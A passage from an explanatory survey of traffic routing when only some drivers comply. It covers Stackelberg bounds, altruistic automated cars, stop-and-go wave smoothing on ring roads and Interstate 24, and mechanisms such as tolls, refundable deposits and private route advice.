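This result doesn't extend to all networks. Bonifaci and colleagues constructed a family of networks in which total travel time can be any multiple of the optimum unless the planner controls every driver. A long through road has k stretches, each free-flowing until local traffic joins it. A group of local drivers lives beside each stretch and has its own road, which takes an hour. Selfish locals prefer the through road as long as their stretch takes less than an hour, so they fill it until it takes nearly that long, and a through driver has to sit in all k queues. The planner can keep some local drivers off the through road, but not all of them along its whole length. Adding stretches therefore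 increases total travel time relative to the optimum without limit.

The construction needs an ever larger network and delays that stay at zero up to a threshold. For a network of fixed size, Bonifaci and colleagues proved that filling the slowest routes first keeps total travel time within a limit, though a large one. They also found that, for any network and any delays, a planner with compliance rate c can keep total travel time no higher than a perfect plan would need for 1 + √(1 − c) times as many trips. With 90% compliance, the planner can therefore keep total travel time no higher than it would be under a perfect plan with 32% more traffic.

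All these bounds assume that every vehicle takes up the same space, but automated cars can drive closer together. In *Stackelberg Routing of Autonomous Cars in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Networks*, Kolarich and Mehr (2022) extended the linear bound to roads shared by automated and human-driven cars. If automated cars add half as much delay as human-driven ones and everyone chooses routes selfishly, the price of anarchy can be as high as 2, compared with 4/3 for human drivers alone. They showed that a planner who routes the automated cars lowers the worst case.

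### When partial compliance is worse than none

A few compliant drivers can make traffic worse than it would be if everyone were selfish, whereas in the cases so far they at worst did no good.

Yi and Wei (2026), in *Routing Equilibrium in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Networks with Altruistic Autonomous Agents*, studied automated cars that each choose the route with the lowest marginal cost, so that they accept a slower trip if it spares others more delay. Human drivers take whichever route is fastest for them. One of their examples is a version of Braess's network with an extra direct road. If a share x of all drivers uses a road, the times, read as minutes, are:

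- start to A: 1 + 10x
- A to finish: 8 + 5x
- start to B: 7 + 2x
- B to finish: 1 + 5x
- A to B: 1 + 3x
- start straight to finish: 18.3 + x

If all drivers are selfish, about 3% go through A only, 53% through B only, and 44% through A and then B. Each trip takes 13.89 minutes, and nobody uses the direct road. If a few drivers are altruistic instead, they choose the route that adds the least to everyone's total travel time. Another car on the route through A only would add 18.8 minutes, of which 13.9 are its own trip and 4.9 are delay to other drivers. The other two routes in use would add more. The empty direct road would add only 18.3 minutes, so the altruistic drivers take it.

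An altruistic car adds 4.4 minutes to its own trip, which would save other drivers 4.9 minutes if none of them changed routes. But some selfish drivers respond to the space it leaves by moving to the route through A and B, which delays others most. This reduces the savings to 4.38 minutes, slightly less than the altruistic car loses. When 4.5% of the cars are altruistic, the average travel time rises from 13.892 to 13.905 minutes.

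That is less than a tenth of one percent, and it disappears as the share of altruistic cars grows. With 10% altruistic cars, the calculated average on the same network is 13.81 minutes, which is lower than with none. Still, a city that introduced such cars in small numbers would see average travel time rise slightly before it fell.

Yi and Wei proved a condition under which a small number of altruistic cars raises total travel time. They assume that delays are linear, that nobody uses the route with the lowest marginal cost when everyone is selfish, that all unused routes are strictly slower than the used ones, and that no used route is a combination of the others. Total travel time then rises if each altruistic car spends more extra minutes than it saves for everyone else, after the selfish drivers have changed routes in response. In the example, each altruistic car spends 4.41 extra minutes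 and saves everyone else 4.38.

They also found that altruistic cars never raise total travel time if the network is a set of parallel roads, or several such sets one after another. These cars have no effect if every route takes the same time when empty, because altruistic and selfish drivers then rank the routes identically.

The results for other networks are less clear. In *Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games*, Hill and Brown (2024) make a favorable case for series-parallel networks. But Yi and Wei cite earlier work by Hill and Brown in which any number of altruistic cars raises total travel time on some networks of this type, so the shape of the network alone evidently doesn't determine whether altruistic cars help.

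Brown and Marden (2020), in *Can Taxes Improve Congestion on All Networks?*, studied tolls and similar rules that apply in the same way to every road network, when drivers differ in how strongly they respond. They proved that any such rule that reduces total travel time on some networks must increase it on others. No single rule for altruistic cars will therefore work well on every network, so a planner needs to know the roads on which it will send them.

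With that knowledge, a planner can avoid the harm by predicting how the selfish drivers will respond before it assigns anyone. The best assignment can then never be worse than having no plan, because the planner could always tell compliant drivers to take the routes that they would have chosen selfishly, and traffic would stay as it was. In Yi and Wei's network, a planner could send the altruistic cars through A instead of along the direct road:

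| Compliant cars | Average if they minimize marginal cost | Average if the planner sends them through A |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 13.89 min | 13.89 min |
| 4.5% | 13.90 min | 13.83 min |
| 10% | 13.81 min | 13.61 min |

The improvement comes from accounting for how human drivers will respond, not from central control alone. Yi and Wei showed that a controller who runs the whole fleet but takes the human drivers' current routes as given produces the same traffic as altruistic cars that choose independently.

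In a large network, working out the best assignment may take too long, and the planner may not be able to predict how other drivers will respond. A cruder precaution is never to put more cars on a road than the system optimum would. In this example the optimum averages 12.97 minutes and leaves the direct road empty, so a planner following this rule would never have sent a car down it. Compliant cars assigned in the optimal proportions would do no harm, but they would also have no effect until they made up about 14% of traffic, because selfish drivers would fill in around them.

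According to Bonifaci and colleagues, José Correa and Nicolás Stier-Moses proved that strategies of this kind never raise the price of anarchy. The guarantee covers the worst case over many networks, so a particular network could still do slightly worse with the plan than without it. A planner who can simulate the network should therefore also compare the total predicted at the expected compliance rate with the total at the selfish equilibrium.

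## The case that a controlled minority is enough: smoothing stop-and-go traffic

In the road networks that Sharon and colleagues modelled, a planner needed 13% to 53% of trips to comply to get the full benefit of a route plan. Supporters of the third view point to smoothing stop-and-go traffic, which seems to take far fewer participants. On a crowded highway, automated cars making up perhaps 5% of the traffic or less may be able to smooth the flow of cars behind them while everyone else drives as usual. Nearly every driver is then a defector, simply because nobody has told them about the plan. Researchers call this mixture of automated and human-driven cars *mixed autonomy*.

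The gain is also of a different kind. Smoother traffic mainly saves fuel and braking, and it may do little for travel time.

### How a jam forms out of nothing

Suppose a driver in dense traffic briefly eases off the accelerator. The driver behind reacts slightly late, finds the gap too small, and slows down a little more than the first driver did. The third slows down more again, and a few dozen cars back somebody has to stop, even though there is no crash or roadworks. Cars then pull away from the front of the jam while others join at the back, so the jam drifts backward along the road.

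Yuki Sugiyama and colleagues showed in 2008 that these *stop-and-go waves* need no cause in the road itself. They had about 20 cars follow one another around a circular single-lane track with no junctions or narrow stretches, and waves still formed.

A single car can damp a stop-and-go wave by driving at the average speed of the traffic instead of copying the car ahead. A gap opens when the car ahead speeds up and closes when it brakes, so the steady car doesn't have to brake. The steady car covers the same distance in the same time as the car ahead. The drivers behind it follow a smoothly moving car, so they drive smoothly too.

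The gap ahead of the controlled car has to be big enough to absorb the wave. If the car in front swings between 5 and 15 meters per second (about 11 to 34 mph) once a minute, a car that holds a steady 10 meters per second needs a gap that can grow and shrink by about 95 meters. That is no problem on a single-lane track, but on a highway other drivers will see the gap as room to move into.

### One steady car among twenty

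Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017), in *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, repeated the 2008 experiment with one car whose speed they could control. They did three runs on a 260-meter ring, with 21 cars in the first two and 22 in the last. They told the other drivers to drive as if in rush hour and to close any gap that opened, so that none of them would smooth the traffic by accident. In each run they waited for a wave to form, let it continue for at least 45 seconds, and then had the controlled car drive steadily.

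The runs used different methods to set the car's speed. In run A, an outside observer picked the speed and software held it. In run B, an observer worked out the speed and a trained human driver held it. In run C, software estimated the right speed from the car's average speed over the previous 38 seconds, roughly one lap. The table compares traffic during the wave with traffic during the best period of control.

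| Run | Fuel per 100 km | Hard braking, per car per km | Cars passing per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: software, speed from outside | 24.6 → 14.1 liters | 8.6 → 0.1 | 1,827 → 2,085 |
| B: trained driver | 21.8 → 17.0 liters | 9.5 → 2.3 | 1,828 → 2,008 |
| C: software, own estimate | 29.0 → 20.9 liters | 9.7 → 2.5 | 1,755 → 1,711 |

Average fuel use across all the cars fell by 43%, 22% and 28%. The first figure, from run A, is somewhat optimistic because it comes from the best of several periods. The controlled car held 7.5 meters per second twice in that run, and the second time the saving was 32%.

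The controlled car also has to drive at the right speed. In run A, 7.5 meters per second matched the average speed of the traffic almost exactly. When the researchers raised it to 8, an increase of about one mile per hour, the controlled car kept catching up with the car ahead and the wave came back. A planner on a real highway has to estimate the right speed from incomplete traffic data.

Smoothing traffic is easier on a ring road in one respect, because the controlled car meets the same wave repeatedly, whereas a car on a highway passes through a wave once.

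### How few cars are enough in theory

In *How many autonomous vehicles are required to stabilize traffic flow?*, Bahavarnia and Taha (2024) calculated the smallest share of automated cars that keeps waves from growing. They also assume a single-lane ring, and they consider only small disturbances.

Imagine that one car's speed wobbles regularly. The next car's speed will wobble too, and the size of the second wobble divided by the first is the second driver's *gain*. A gain above 1 means that the driver makes the wobble bigger. In the model, a driver's acceleration depends on a₁, the response to the gap, a₂, the response to the driver's own speed, and a₃, the response to the speed of the car ahead. Drivers enlarge some wobbles whenever

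2a₁ > a₂² − a₃².

So drivers who react strongly to the gap but weakly to speed tend to create waves. Bahavarnia and Taha use a₁ = 0.94, a₂ = 1.5 and a₃ = 0.9, which makes the left side 1.88 and the right side 1.44. The gain then peaks at about 1.024, for a wobble that repeats every 14 seconds. At 2.4% growth per car, the wobble is about 11 times as large after 100 cars.

Now let a share c of the cars be automated. Write F for the gain of a human driver and G for the gain of an automated car. Small disturbances die out if the gains of all the cars on the ring, multiplied together, come to no more than 1. In logarithms, the condition is

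(1 − c) · ln F + c · ln G ≤ 0

for wobbles of every frequency. It follows that c must be at least 1/(J + 1), where J is the smallest value of −ln G / ln F among the wobbles that human drivers enlarge. J is the number of human drivers that one automated car can offset.

The answer depends on how the automated car is allowed to behave. Bahavarnia and Taha limited each of its three responses to between 0.01 and 2 and found that J is about 185, so one automated car can stabilize 184 human drivers. A ring with 400 human drivers needs three automated cars, a compliance rate of well under 1%. The 184 drivers together amplify the worst wobble about 80 times, and the automated car reduces it about 82-fold.

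The controlled car does this by barely responding to the car ahead, so with these settings it takes more than three minutes to correct two thirds of an error in its gap. Looser limits would let one car offset more drivers, but it would correct those errors even more slowly.

In earlier, more optimistic theory, one automated car can stabilize any number of others if there is no noise and no limit on how strongly it responds. *Smoothing Traffic Flow via Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (2018) proves that one automated car can guide the whole group to a chosen speed, within limits, although it cannot produce every arrangement of speeds and gaps. Bahavarnia and Taha warn of a "huge gap" between their idealized conditions and real roads, where jams are large disturbances and drivers can change lanes.

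Still, the formula explains why damping a wave takes so few participants while reserving a crossing takes nearly all of them. At a crossing where every car must comply, one car's reliability can't make up for another's unreliability. In a traffic wave, human drivers have gains slightly above 1 and the automated car has a gain far below 1, so one automated car can cancel the effect of many human drivers. The cars behind it also follow the plan, even unknowingly, because without a second lane they can't go faster than the car in front.

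### Cruise control that learns

Real traffic is messier than traffic on a ring road, so researchers have trained automated cars on recordings of it. Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues (2024), in *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used drives recorded on Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee. In their simulator, the first car replays a recorded drive, an automated car follows it, and 24 simulated human drivers follow the automated car. The automated car's software learns by trial and error, losing points for the fuel burned by its own car and the 24 behind it, for sharp acceleration, and for gaps that are too large or too small.

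The software receives the car's own speed, the speed of the car directly ahead, and the gap between them. A central program, the *speed planner*, also supplies target speeds for the car's present position and for points up to a kilometer down the road.

The researchers then simulated 200 cars on six drives that they had not used for training. They ran each drive with 10% and with 4% automated cars, and with and without other drivers changing lanes. The table shows how much the average miles per gallon of all 200 cars rose, compared with traffic that has no automated cars.

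| Drive | 10%, no lane changes | 10%, lane changes | 4%, no lane changes | 4%, lane changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (mostly free-flowing) | 7.3% | 8.4% | 4.3% | 6.1% |
| 2 | 10.9% | 12.6% | 7.0% | 9.4% |
| 3 | 14.7% | 14.5% | 9.0% | 7.2% |
| 4 | 15.0% | 13.2% | 9.2% | 8.5% |
| 5 | 22.6% | 15.8% | 17.1% | 8.4% |
| 6 (many waves) | 29.0% | 18.6% | 20.0% | 15.4% |
| Average | 16.6% | 13.8% | 11.1% | 9.2% |

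With 4% automated cars, traffic gets about two thirds of the benefit it gets with 10%, so the first few automated cars add the most benefit. But automated cars that keep large gaps take up road space. On drive 6, with 4% automated cars and lane changes, about 5% fewer cars got through. On a road that is already full, that could mean a longer queue.

Most of the gain came from how each automated car responded to the car in front of it, and central planning added a modest amount. On drive 6, with 4% automated cars and no lane changes, the improvement was 20.0% with the speed planner and 16.9% without it.

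In these simulations, Lichtlé and colleagues set up the human drivers so that waves grow whenever traffic moves slower than about 40 mph. Real drivers do create waves, but how fast the simulated waves grow, and therefore how much smoothing them can save, depends on this setup.

### A hundred cars on Interstate 24

The largest road test took place on the same highway. *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023) describes how the CIRCLES project, a collaboration of researchers from Berkeley, Vanderbilt, Temple and Rutgers, sent 100 specially equipped cars into rush-hour traffic on five mornings in the week of 14 November 2022. The cars drove through a 4.2-mile stretch where 276 cameras track every vehicle.

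Lee, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles*, describe how the system worked:

1. Each test car reported its position and speed every second. A commercial service, INRIX, supplied average speeds for segments of about half a mile, roughly three minutes late.
2. The speed planner, running on a central server, merged the two into an estimate of current traffic. It then smoothed the estimate into a target speed for each point along the road, with a further step intended to spread the cars in a jam over a longer stretch.
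3. The cars fetched their targets over the mobile phone network.
4. A small computer in each car weighed the target against what the car could sense and adjusted the cruise control, in some models by electronically "pressing" the buttons on the steering wheel.

Ninety-seven of the 100 cars ran this version of the cruise control, which was trained in simulation. The software could not set a speed more than 15 mph below or 5 mph above the car's speed over the previous second. The central plan was therefore only a suggestion even for these cars, and each car's own safety system could override it.

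The clearest published measurement concerns a single car that ran a different controller. *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues, 2023) analyzes a Toyota that drove in one of the four lanes for about 40 minutes on 16 November, and compares the cars ahead of it with those behind it as a wave passed. *IEEE Control Systems* published the result in 2025, along with the project's other articles.

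In the 400 meters behind the Toyota, the variance of speeds was 52% lower than ahead of it. Variance squares the differences between speeds, so the typical deviation fell by less, from about 4.4 to 3.1 meters per second. In a lane with no automated car, the wave carried on through the whole stretch. The effect faded with distance:

| Cars up to this far behind the Toyota | Speed variance, compared with the 1,400 m ahead of it |
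|---|---|
| 200 m | −58% |
| 400 m | −52% |
| 600 m | −52% |
| 800 m | −41% |
| 1,000 m | −22% |
| 1,200 m | −11% |
| 1,400 m | +5% |

This is good evidence that the ring-road effect exists on a real highway, but it comes from one car and one wave. If each car in slow traffic occupies about 20 meters of lane, then 600 meters holds 30 cars, and automated cars would have to make up roughly 3% of each lane for their effects to join up. That is six times the share in Bahavarnia and Taha's example, but still very small. Hayat and colleagues expected the 100 test cars to make up 1% to 3% of traffic, which would have left parts of the road beyond the cars' effect.

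The fleet's effect on overall traffic is much less clear. Vanderbilt University's project page, *CIRCLES*, puts the share of automated cars at about 5% and states that the test showed they can smooth waves and cut fuel use for every vehicle, but it gives no figure for the saving. To measure the saving, researchers would have to know how the same morning's traffic would have behaved without the 100 cars. They would also have to calculate fuel use, because roadside cameras record only how cars move. On the ring, Stern and colleagues could read fuel use from every car's diagnostics. *Validation and Calibration of Energy Models with Real Vehicle Data* (2025) notes that the project's energy results rely heavily on the accuracy of its fuel models.

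In Temple University's *Experiment on smart interstate may pave the way to better fuel efficiency* (2022), the mathematician Benjamin Seibold, one of the project's leaders, said he expected steadier rides, lower fuel use and less wear on cars and drivers. The researchers did not promise shorter trips, and Seibold said, "These vehicles will not eliminate congestion." Stop-and-go waves were still common in 2024, when the same cameras recorded the nine weeks of weekday mornings used in *Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing* (2026).

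### Drivers who cut in

The approach's main weakness is the gap in front of the steady car. On a highway with several lanes, drivers in the next lane move into it. These selfish defectors interfere with the plan, unlike the drivers who follow along. The steady car loses the room it needs to absorb the next slowdown and may have to brake, which starts a new wave behind it. Stern and colleagues point out that lane changes can set off waves by themselves, although the resulting gap may calm the lane the driver left.

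Unfortunately, the controlled car needs the largest gap, and so attracts the most cut-ins, while the wave is still strong. In Stern and colleagues' run A, it no longer kept a large gap once the wave had died down.

A cut-in can also take an automated car out of the plan. If another car cut in too close to Hayat and colleagues' Toyota, the controller could switch itself off, as ordinary cruise control does. The human driver then had to restore a suitable gap before switching it back on. The system could not engage below 20 mph, so in slow traffic the driver sometimes had to follow the computer's instructions by hand while a researcher in the passenger seat monitored them.

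In the simulations by Lichtlé and colleagues, lane changes cut the average fuel benefit by about a sixth, both with 4% and with 10% automated cars. The loss was much greater on some drives, such as drive 5, where the improvement with 4% automated cars fell by about half, from 17.1% to 8.4%. On the two drives with the smallest benefits, lane changes increased them. Cut-ins also used the empty road space, and the most cars got through when drivers were free to fill the gaps.

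Designers can limit the damage in several ways, none of them free:

- **Smaller gaps.** Lichtlé and colleagues made the automated car speed up whenever its gap exceeded 120 meters or six seconds, whichever was longer. They found that a higher limit saved more fuel but usually let fewer cars through.
- **Gentler reactions.** Lee and colleagues built software that recognizes a harmless cut-in and softens the braking that would otherwise follow. In one example, a car moved in 65 meters ahead, and the software smoothed the response for 2.9 seconds. This prevents needless braking but doesn't restore the gap.
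- **Attention to the cars behind.** *Virtual Rings on Highways* (2022) proposes automated cars that respond to the traffic behind them as well as ahead, on the reasoning that drivers who benefit are less likely to overtake. Its analysis covers a single lane and leaves lane changes to future work.

Adding more automated cars may be the simplest remedy. On average over the six simulated drives, fuel economy improved by 13.8% when 10% of cars were automated and there were lane changes, compared with 11.1% when 4% were automated and there were no lane changes.

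## The case for making the plan worth following: tolls, refunds and credible advice

A driver who moves into the gap ahead of a steady car gains a few meters and faces no penalty for any braking that follows. Mechanism designers, the economists and engineers who write rules for self-interested people, would blame the rules. They think the compliance rate c depends largely on the planner, who should set rules that are in people's own interest to follow.

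A rule is *incentive compatible* if following it is each participant's own best choice. The half-and-half plan for Pigou's roads is not, because a driver sent the long way saves 30 minutes by taking the other road. A planner can fix this by changing what each road costs the driver or what the driver knows when choosing a road.

### A toll on the short road

At the optimal split, each driver on Pigou's short road delays the others by half an hour in total. A *marginal-cost toll* charges drivers for this delay, so it should be worth half an hour of a driver's time. A driver on the short road then spends 30 minutes and pays the equivalent of another 30, while a driver on the long road spends 60 minutes and pays nothing. Nobody gains by switching, so the optimal split holds without instructions.

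Suppose a share s of drivers ignores the toll, perhaps because they dodge the cameras or never notice the sign, and all of them take the short road. A paying driver joins them only if the trip and the toll together cost less than the hour on the long road, which is true while fewer than half of all drivers are on the short road. So if s is at most half, just enough paying drivers stay away to keep the short road at half of all drivers.

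| Drivers who ignore the toll | Share on the short road | Average travel time | Toll revenue per driver, as time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 45.0 min | 15.0 min |
| 10% | 50% | 45.0 min | 12.0 min |
| 25% | 50% | 45.0 min | 7.5 min |
| 50% | 50% | 45.0 min | 0 |
| 75% | 75% | 48.8 min | 0 |

The travel times are the same as when a planner reassigns compliant drivers to make up for the selfish ones, but that planner has to know how many selfish drivers there are. With a toll, the paying drivers adjust on their own, so the planner doesn't need to know how many defectors there are or who they are. The planner does need to know how delay grows with traffic to set the toll, though small errors matter little. A toll worth 24 minutes instead of 30 would put 60% of the drivers on the short road and raise the average travel time to 45.6 minutes.

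As the last column of the table shows, when everybody pays, travel time plus the toll is still equivalent to an hour for each driver, just as with no plan, and the whole gain goes to whoever collects the toll. Drivers come out ahead only if the planner returns the revenue to them, for example in equal shares. Evasion by up to half the drivers doesn't change the traffic, but it reduces the refund that might persuade the others to accept the toll.

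### Paying drivers to accept tolls

Because the public tends to oppose road pricing, Hanna, Sharon and colleagues (2019) proposed a voluntary tolling system in *Selecting Compliant Agents for Opt-in Micro-Tolling*. Drivers who join receive an incentive, such as a lump sum, and then pay tolls on every road they use, while everyone else drives for free.

The toll on each road moves gradually towards a multiple of the delay there, which is the current travel time minus the travel time on an empty road. In the fourth-power formula that transport engineers use, the delay that one more car causes everyone else is four times its own delay. A toll of this type can therefore approximate the marginal cost without a traffic forecast.

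With a limited budget, the planner has to choose whom to recruit. Recruiting a driver with only one possible route doesn't help, because tolls can't change that driver's route. Hanna and colleagues score each driver by comparing the fastest route with the route the driver would choose if charged tolls. The score is how much lower the toll is on the second route, which approximates the delay spared to others, minus the value of the time the driver loses. If two scores are nearly equal, the driver who values time less ranks higher. The planner recruits everyone above a cutoff.

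The simulations covered morning traffic in Austin and standard test scenarios for Sioux Falls and San Antonio, with traffic lights, stop signs and queues that back up through junctions. Drivers reconsidered their route at every junction. In San Antonio, recruiting 7.6% of the drivers improved the total by 10.9% compared with no tolls. In Sioux Falls, recruiting 18.7% improved it by 21.1%. In Austin, the planner had to recruit about 40% of the drivers to get the most out of the scheme, half as many as when it recruited at random.

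These figures measure something different from the few percent that Sharon and colleagues found in their static models, though they look far better. Hanna and colleagues weighted each minute by its value to the driver, drawing those values from the distribution of personal income in the United States, so a minute saved for a richer driver counts for more. Their model also includes queues, which the static models leave out. The scoring favors selecting drivers who value their time least, so the scheme would mostly pay poorer people to take slower roads. Hanna and colleagues also assumed that every driver the planner selects agrees to join.

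Full participation was not always best. When tolls reacted quickly to traffic, the benefit peaked with around 20% of drivers paying, then stayed flat or fell as more paid. According to Hanna and colleagues, a jump in the toll sends too many payers to another road at once, the toll there jumps too, and they come back. Drivers who ignore tolls don't switch roads in response, so a moderate number of them steadies the traffic. Slower tolls also reduce the swings but lag behind the traffic.

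### A deposit that shrinks with each deviation

Li, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *A Cooperative Compliance Control Framework for Socially Optimal Mixed Traffic Routing*, charge drivers for disobeying instead of for using a road. Their *refundable toll* works as follows:

1. Each driver puts tokens into a digital wallet before setting off, and the planner assigns a route.
2. At every junction the planner checks whether the driver has taken the assigned turn. A driver who complies all the way gets the full deposit back.
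3. After a deviation, the planner deducts tokens and works out a new route from where the driver now is, using current traffic.
4. The planner chooses the deduction by weighing its size against how fast it should push the driver's probability of complying towards a target, such as 90%.

To do this the planner needs a model of how drivers respond. Li and colleagues assume that a driver complies with probability

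1 / (1 + e^(A − B)),

where A is the cost of the assigned route and B is the cost of the driver's preferred route plus the deductions. If A and B are equal, the driver complies half the time. A compliance probability of 90% requires B to exceed A by about 2.2 units. B includes tokens that the driver has already lost, although a calculating driver would ignore those, since complying does not bring them back.

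When some stubborn drivers never comply, the planner raises the compliance target for everyone else. If the goal is 90% compliance on average and 5% of drivers are stubborn, the others must comply 94.7% of the time. If 10% are stubborn, the others must always comply, and if more than 10% are, the goal cannot be met.

Li and colleagues simulated 1,000 trips on a map of Boston with 37 junctions and 58 road links. Their scheme cut the average trip by 23%, from 22.4 minutes to 17.2, and the longest from 35.5 to 22.3. The number of road links that took more than twice their empty-road time fell from eight to zero. Compliance rose from zero to about 90% after five junctions.

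Much of this follows from the setup of the comparison. Baseline drivers choose routes by empty-road travel times, ignoring congestion, so an ordinary navigation app would have given them part of the 23% gain. All drivers left at the same moment. The rise in compliance comes from an assumed formula in which every driver is equally sensitive to deductions and none is stubborn, so the simulation did not test the provision for stubborn drivers. It does show that a planner can re-plan and raise the price each time a driver deviates within a single trip.

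### Advice that reveals just enough

A planner who knows more than the drivers can sometimes make a plan worth following through advice alone, without tolls or refunds. In *information design*, the planner decides in advance what to tell drivers in each situation, and the drivers know this policy. The advice works only if it meets the *obedience constraint*, which requires each recommended route to be at least as good for the driver as any other, given what the recommendation reveals. According to *Robust Information Design with Heterogeneous Beliefs in Bayesian Congestion Games* (Hu and Ferguson, 2026), planners can restrict themselves to plain route recommendations, because recommendations that drivers are willing to follow can achieve any outcome that more elaborate messages can.

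Suppose that a crash adds an hour and a half to every trip on Pigou's short road on half of all mornings, and that only the planner knows which mornings. If the planner tells everyone the truth, all drivers take the long road on crash mornings and the short road on clear ones, and every trip takes an hour. If the planner says nothing, a quarter of the drivers take the short road each morning, and the average trip over all mornings still takes an hour.

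Now suppose the planner sends private advice to each phone. On crash mornings everyone gets "long". On clear mornings a randomly chosen half gets "long" and the other half gets "short".

- A driver told "short" knows that the road is clear and needs only 30 minutes, so they follow the advice.
- A driver told "long" can't tell whether there has been a crash. Among the mornings with this advice, two out of three are crash mornings. Turning off onto the short road would take 90 minutes on those and 30 on the rest, or 70 on average. The long road takes 60, so the driver follows the advice too.

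Traffic is then at the optimum every morning, with an average of 45 minutes on clear mornings, and nobody has paid anything.

The scheme fails if drivers think crashes are rare, because someone who believes they happen on fewer than a third of mornings would do better to ignore advice to take the long way. To keep such drivers following the advice, the planner has to send fewer people the long way on clear mornings, so that a crash is more often the reason for the advice. If b is the lowest crash rate that any driver believes in, the planner can send at most a share √(b / (2(1 − b))) of drivers the long way on clear mornings, and never needs to send more than half.

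| Lowest crash rate that any driver believes in | Share told "long" on clear mornings | Average on clear mornings |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 or more | 50% | 45.0 min |
| 20% | 35% | 46.3 min |
| 10% | 24% | 49.2 min |
| 5% | 16% | 51.8 min |
| 0% | none | 60.0 min |

Hu and Ferguson studied this trade-off for any number of parallel roads with linear delays. They proved that requiring the advice to work for a wider range of beliefs never lowers total travel time and may raise it. Recommending the selfish equilibrium for the actual conditions, as in the last row of the table, is safe whatever drivers believe, but it gives up the benefit of planning. At the other extreme, they constructed a case in which the planner has only one recommendation to give and drivers are exactly indifferent about following it, so the slightest difference in belief breaks the scheme. In simulated networks with five roads,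 the extra travel time grew with the range of beliefs, and in some networks, once the range was wide enough, no advice the planner was allowed to give would have kept every driver obedient.

A bigger practical obstacle is that the planner has to know more than the drivers do. A driver who sees live travel times for both roads in another app knows that the short road is clear. Drivers would also have to accept an app that deliberately withholds information.

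### When only some drivers get the advice

*Information Design in Non-atomic Routing Games with Partial Participation* (Zhu and Savla, 2020) derives the best messaging policy when only a fixed share of drivers receives messages. The others choose routes using their general knowledge of the roads. The paper compares private advice, which can differ from phone to phone, with a single public message such as a roadside sign.

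In one of their examples, five units of traffic choose between two roads. With f units on a road, the travel times, read as minutes, are 5 + 4f on the first road and 25 + 2f on the second in 60% of cases. In the other 40%, they are 20 + f and 15 + 2f. The table shows the resulting average trip times. A planner who could command everyone could get the average down to the optimum of 21.5 minutes.

| Drivers who receive messages | Planner tells them the truth | Best public message | Best private advice |
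|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 22.7 min | 22.7 min | 22.7 min |
| 25% | 22.6 min | 22.6 min | 22.3 min |
| 50% | 23.0 min | 22.7 min | 21.9 min |
| 100% | 23.7 min | 22.7 min | 21.9 min |

Telling every driver the truth about the roads is worse than telling them nothing, because they all take the first road whenever it is quicker. When at least half the drivers receive messages, the best public message reveals no information. Private advice works better, and giving it to half the drivers is enough to get its full benefit. The uninformed half all take the first road, but the best plan puts more than half of all drivers there whether or not it is quicker, so the planner sends some of the informed drivers there too.

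Zhu and Savla proved that, with the best private advice, the average trip never gets longer as more drivers receive it. The proof covers any two parallel roads with linear delays, and a particular class of policies on any number of parallel roads. The average trip therefore won't get longer if more people sign up than expected. It can get longer if fewer sign up or some stop listening, as it does in the table when the share of drivers receiving advice falls from 50% to 25%.

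In *Multi-hop Control Scheme for Urban Traffic Congestion Mitigation with Non-Compliant Users*, Farahani, Zhang and colleagues studied drivers who refuse routing advice. Their planner asks some drivers to pass through certain checkpoints but lets them take the fastest route in between, which makes the detours less unfair than fully prescribed routes. On a small test network with 13 junctions and six checkpoints, total travel time stayed close to the full-compliance level even when half the drivers ignored the advice. Once the share ignoring it passed a threshold, the benefit suddenly disappeared. With three checkpoints, the benefit shrank gradually from the start.

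Between 10% and 50% noncompliance, the number of checkpoints that the average driver visited fell by about 40%, while the total unfairness that drivers perceived hardly changed. Farahani and colleagues infer that the drivers who still complied took longer detours to make up for those who didn't. They suggest compensating these drivers, or having people take turns from day to day.

If drivers on Pigou's roads took turns using the short road, each would average 45 minutes, compared with an hour without a plan. But a driver who used the short road every day while the others took turns would need only 30 minutes. Drivers therefore have an incentive to follow the rota only if breaking it carries a penalty, such as losing later turns on the short road.

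### What drivers have accepted so far

Field evidence mostly concerns advice that adds little to drivers' travel time. In the Google Maps experiment, Arora and Kreidieh sent trips only onto alternatives with similar travel times, so the design came close to meeting the obedience constraint. Speeds on the affected roads rose by 0.5% at the morning and evening peaks. People who do not use the app also benefited, as would a user who ignored the advice, so faster roads alone give nobody a reason to comply.

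A very large number of people may take a suggested route when it also benefits them. Google reports that 45 million people in Brazil took a route that its app marked as fuel-efficient in September 2025, and estimates that this saved 2.1 million liters of fuel, or about a twentieth of a liter per person. Google doesn't report how many people saw such a route and turned it down, and those who took one were saving their own fuel, so these figures are weak evidence of drivers' willingness to make sacrifices for other people.

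*The impact of digital navigation on travel behaviour* described SOCRATES 2.0, a European project that piloted route guidance around Amsterdam for the good of the whole network, but in 2022 it had no findings from the project to report. The article also discusses a model of Rio de Janeiro around the 2016 Olympics. In it, drivers who kept to their habitual routes took up to 7% longer than those who followed either the individually fastest or the socially best routes, and it was unclear whether the socially best routes had any advantage over the fastest ones. If that is typical, a planner would be asking drivers to give up their fastest routes for a benefit too small to show them.

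Advice that drivers willingly follow can also make traffic worse. *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services* (2024) simulated three cities with 0% to 100% of vehicles following a navigation service. As more vehicles followed it, the recommended routes converged on fewer roads. In heavy traffic, the services cut carbon emissions at low adoption, but the benefit shrank as adoption grew, and emissions sometimes rose instead.

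### Where incentives fall short

Tolls are paid in money, which people value differently. Suppose the toll on Pigou's short road is $10. To a driver who values an hour at $20 it feels like 30 minutes, which is the right amount, but to one who values an hour at $40 it feels like only 15. If 70% of drivers are in the second, richer group, they all take the short road, and the average trip takes 47.4 minutes instead of 45. Raising the toll to $20 restores the optimum but keeps every poorer driver on the long road every day. A planner could find the right toll by adjusting it until half the traffic uses each road, but this would not make the toll fairer. Li and colleagues mention a proposal called CARMA, which gives all drivers credits that they can't buy or sell and lets them use these to bid for express lanes. Brown and Marden proved that a uniform toll rule can also make some networks worse.

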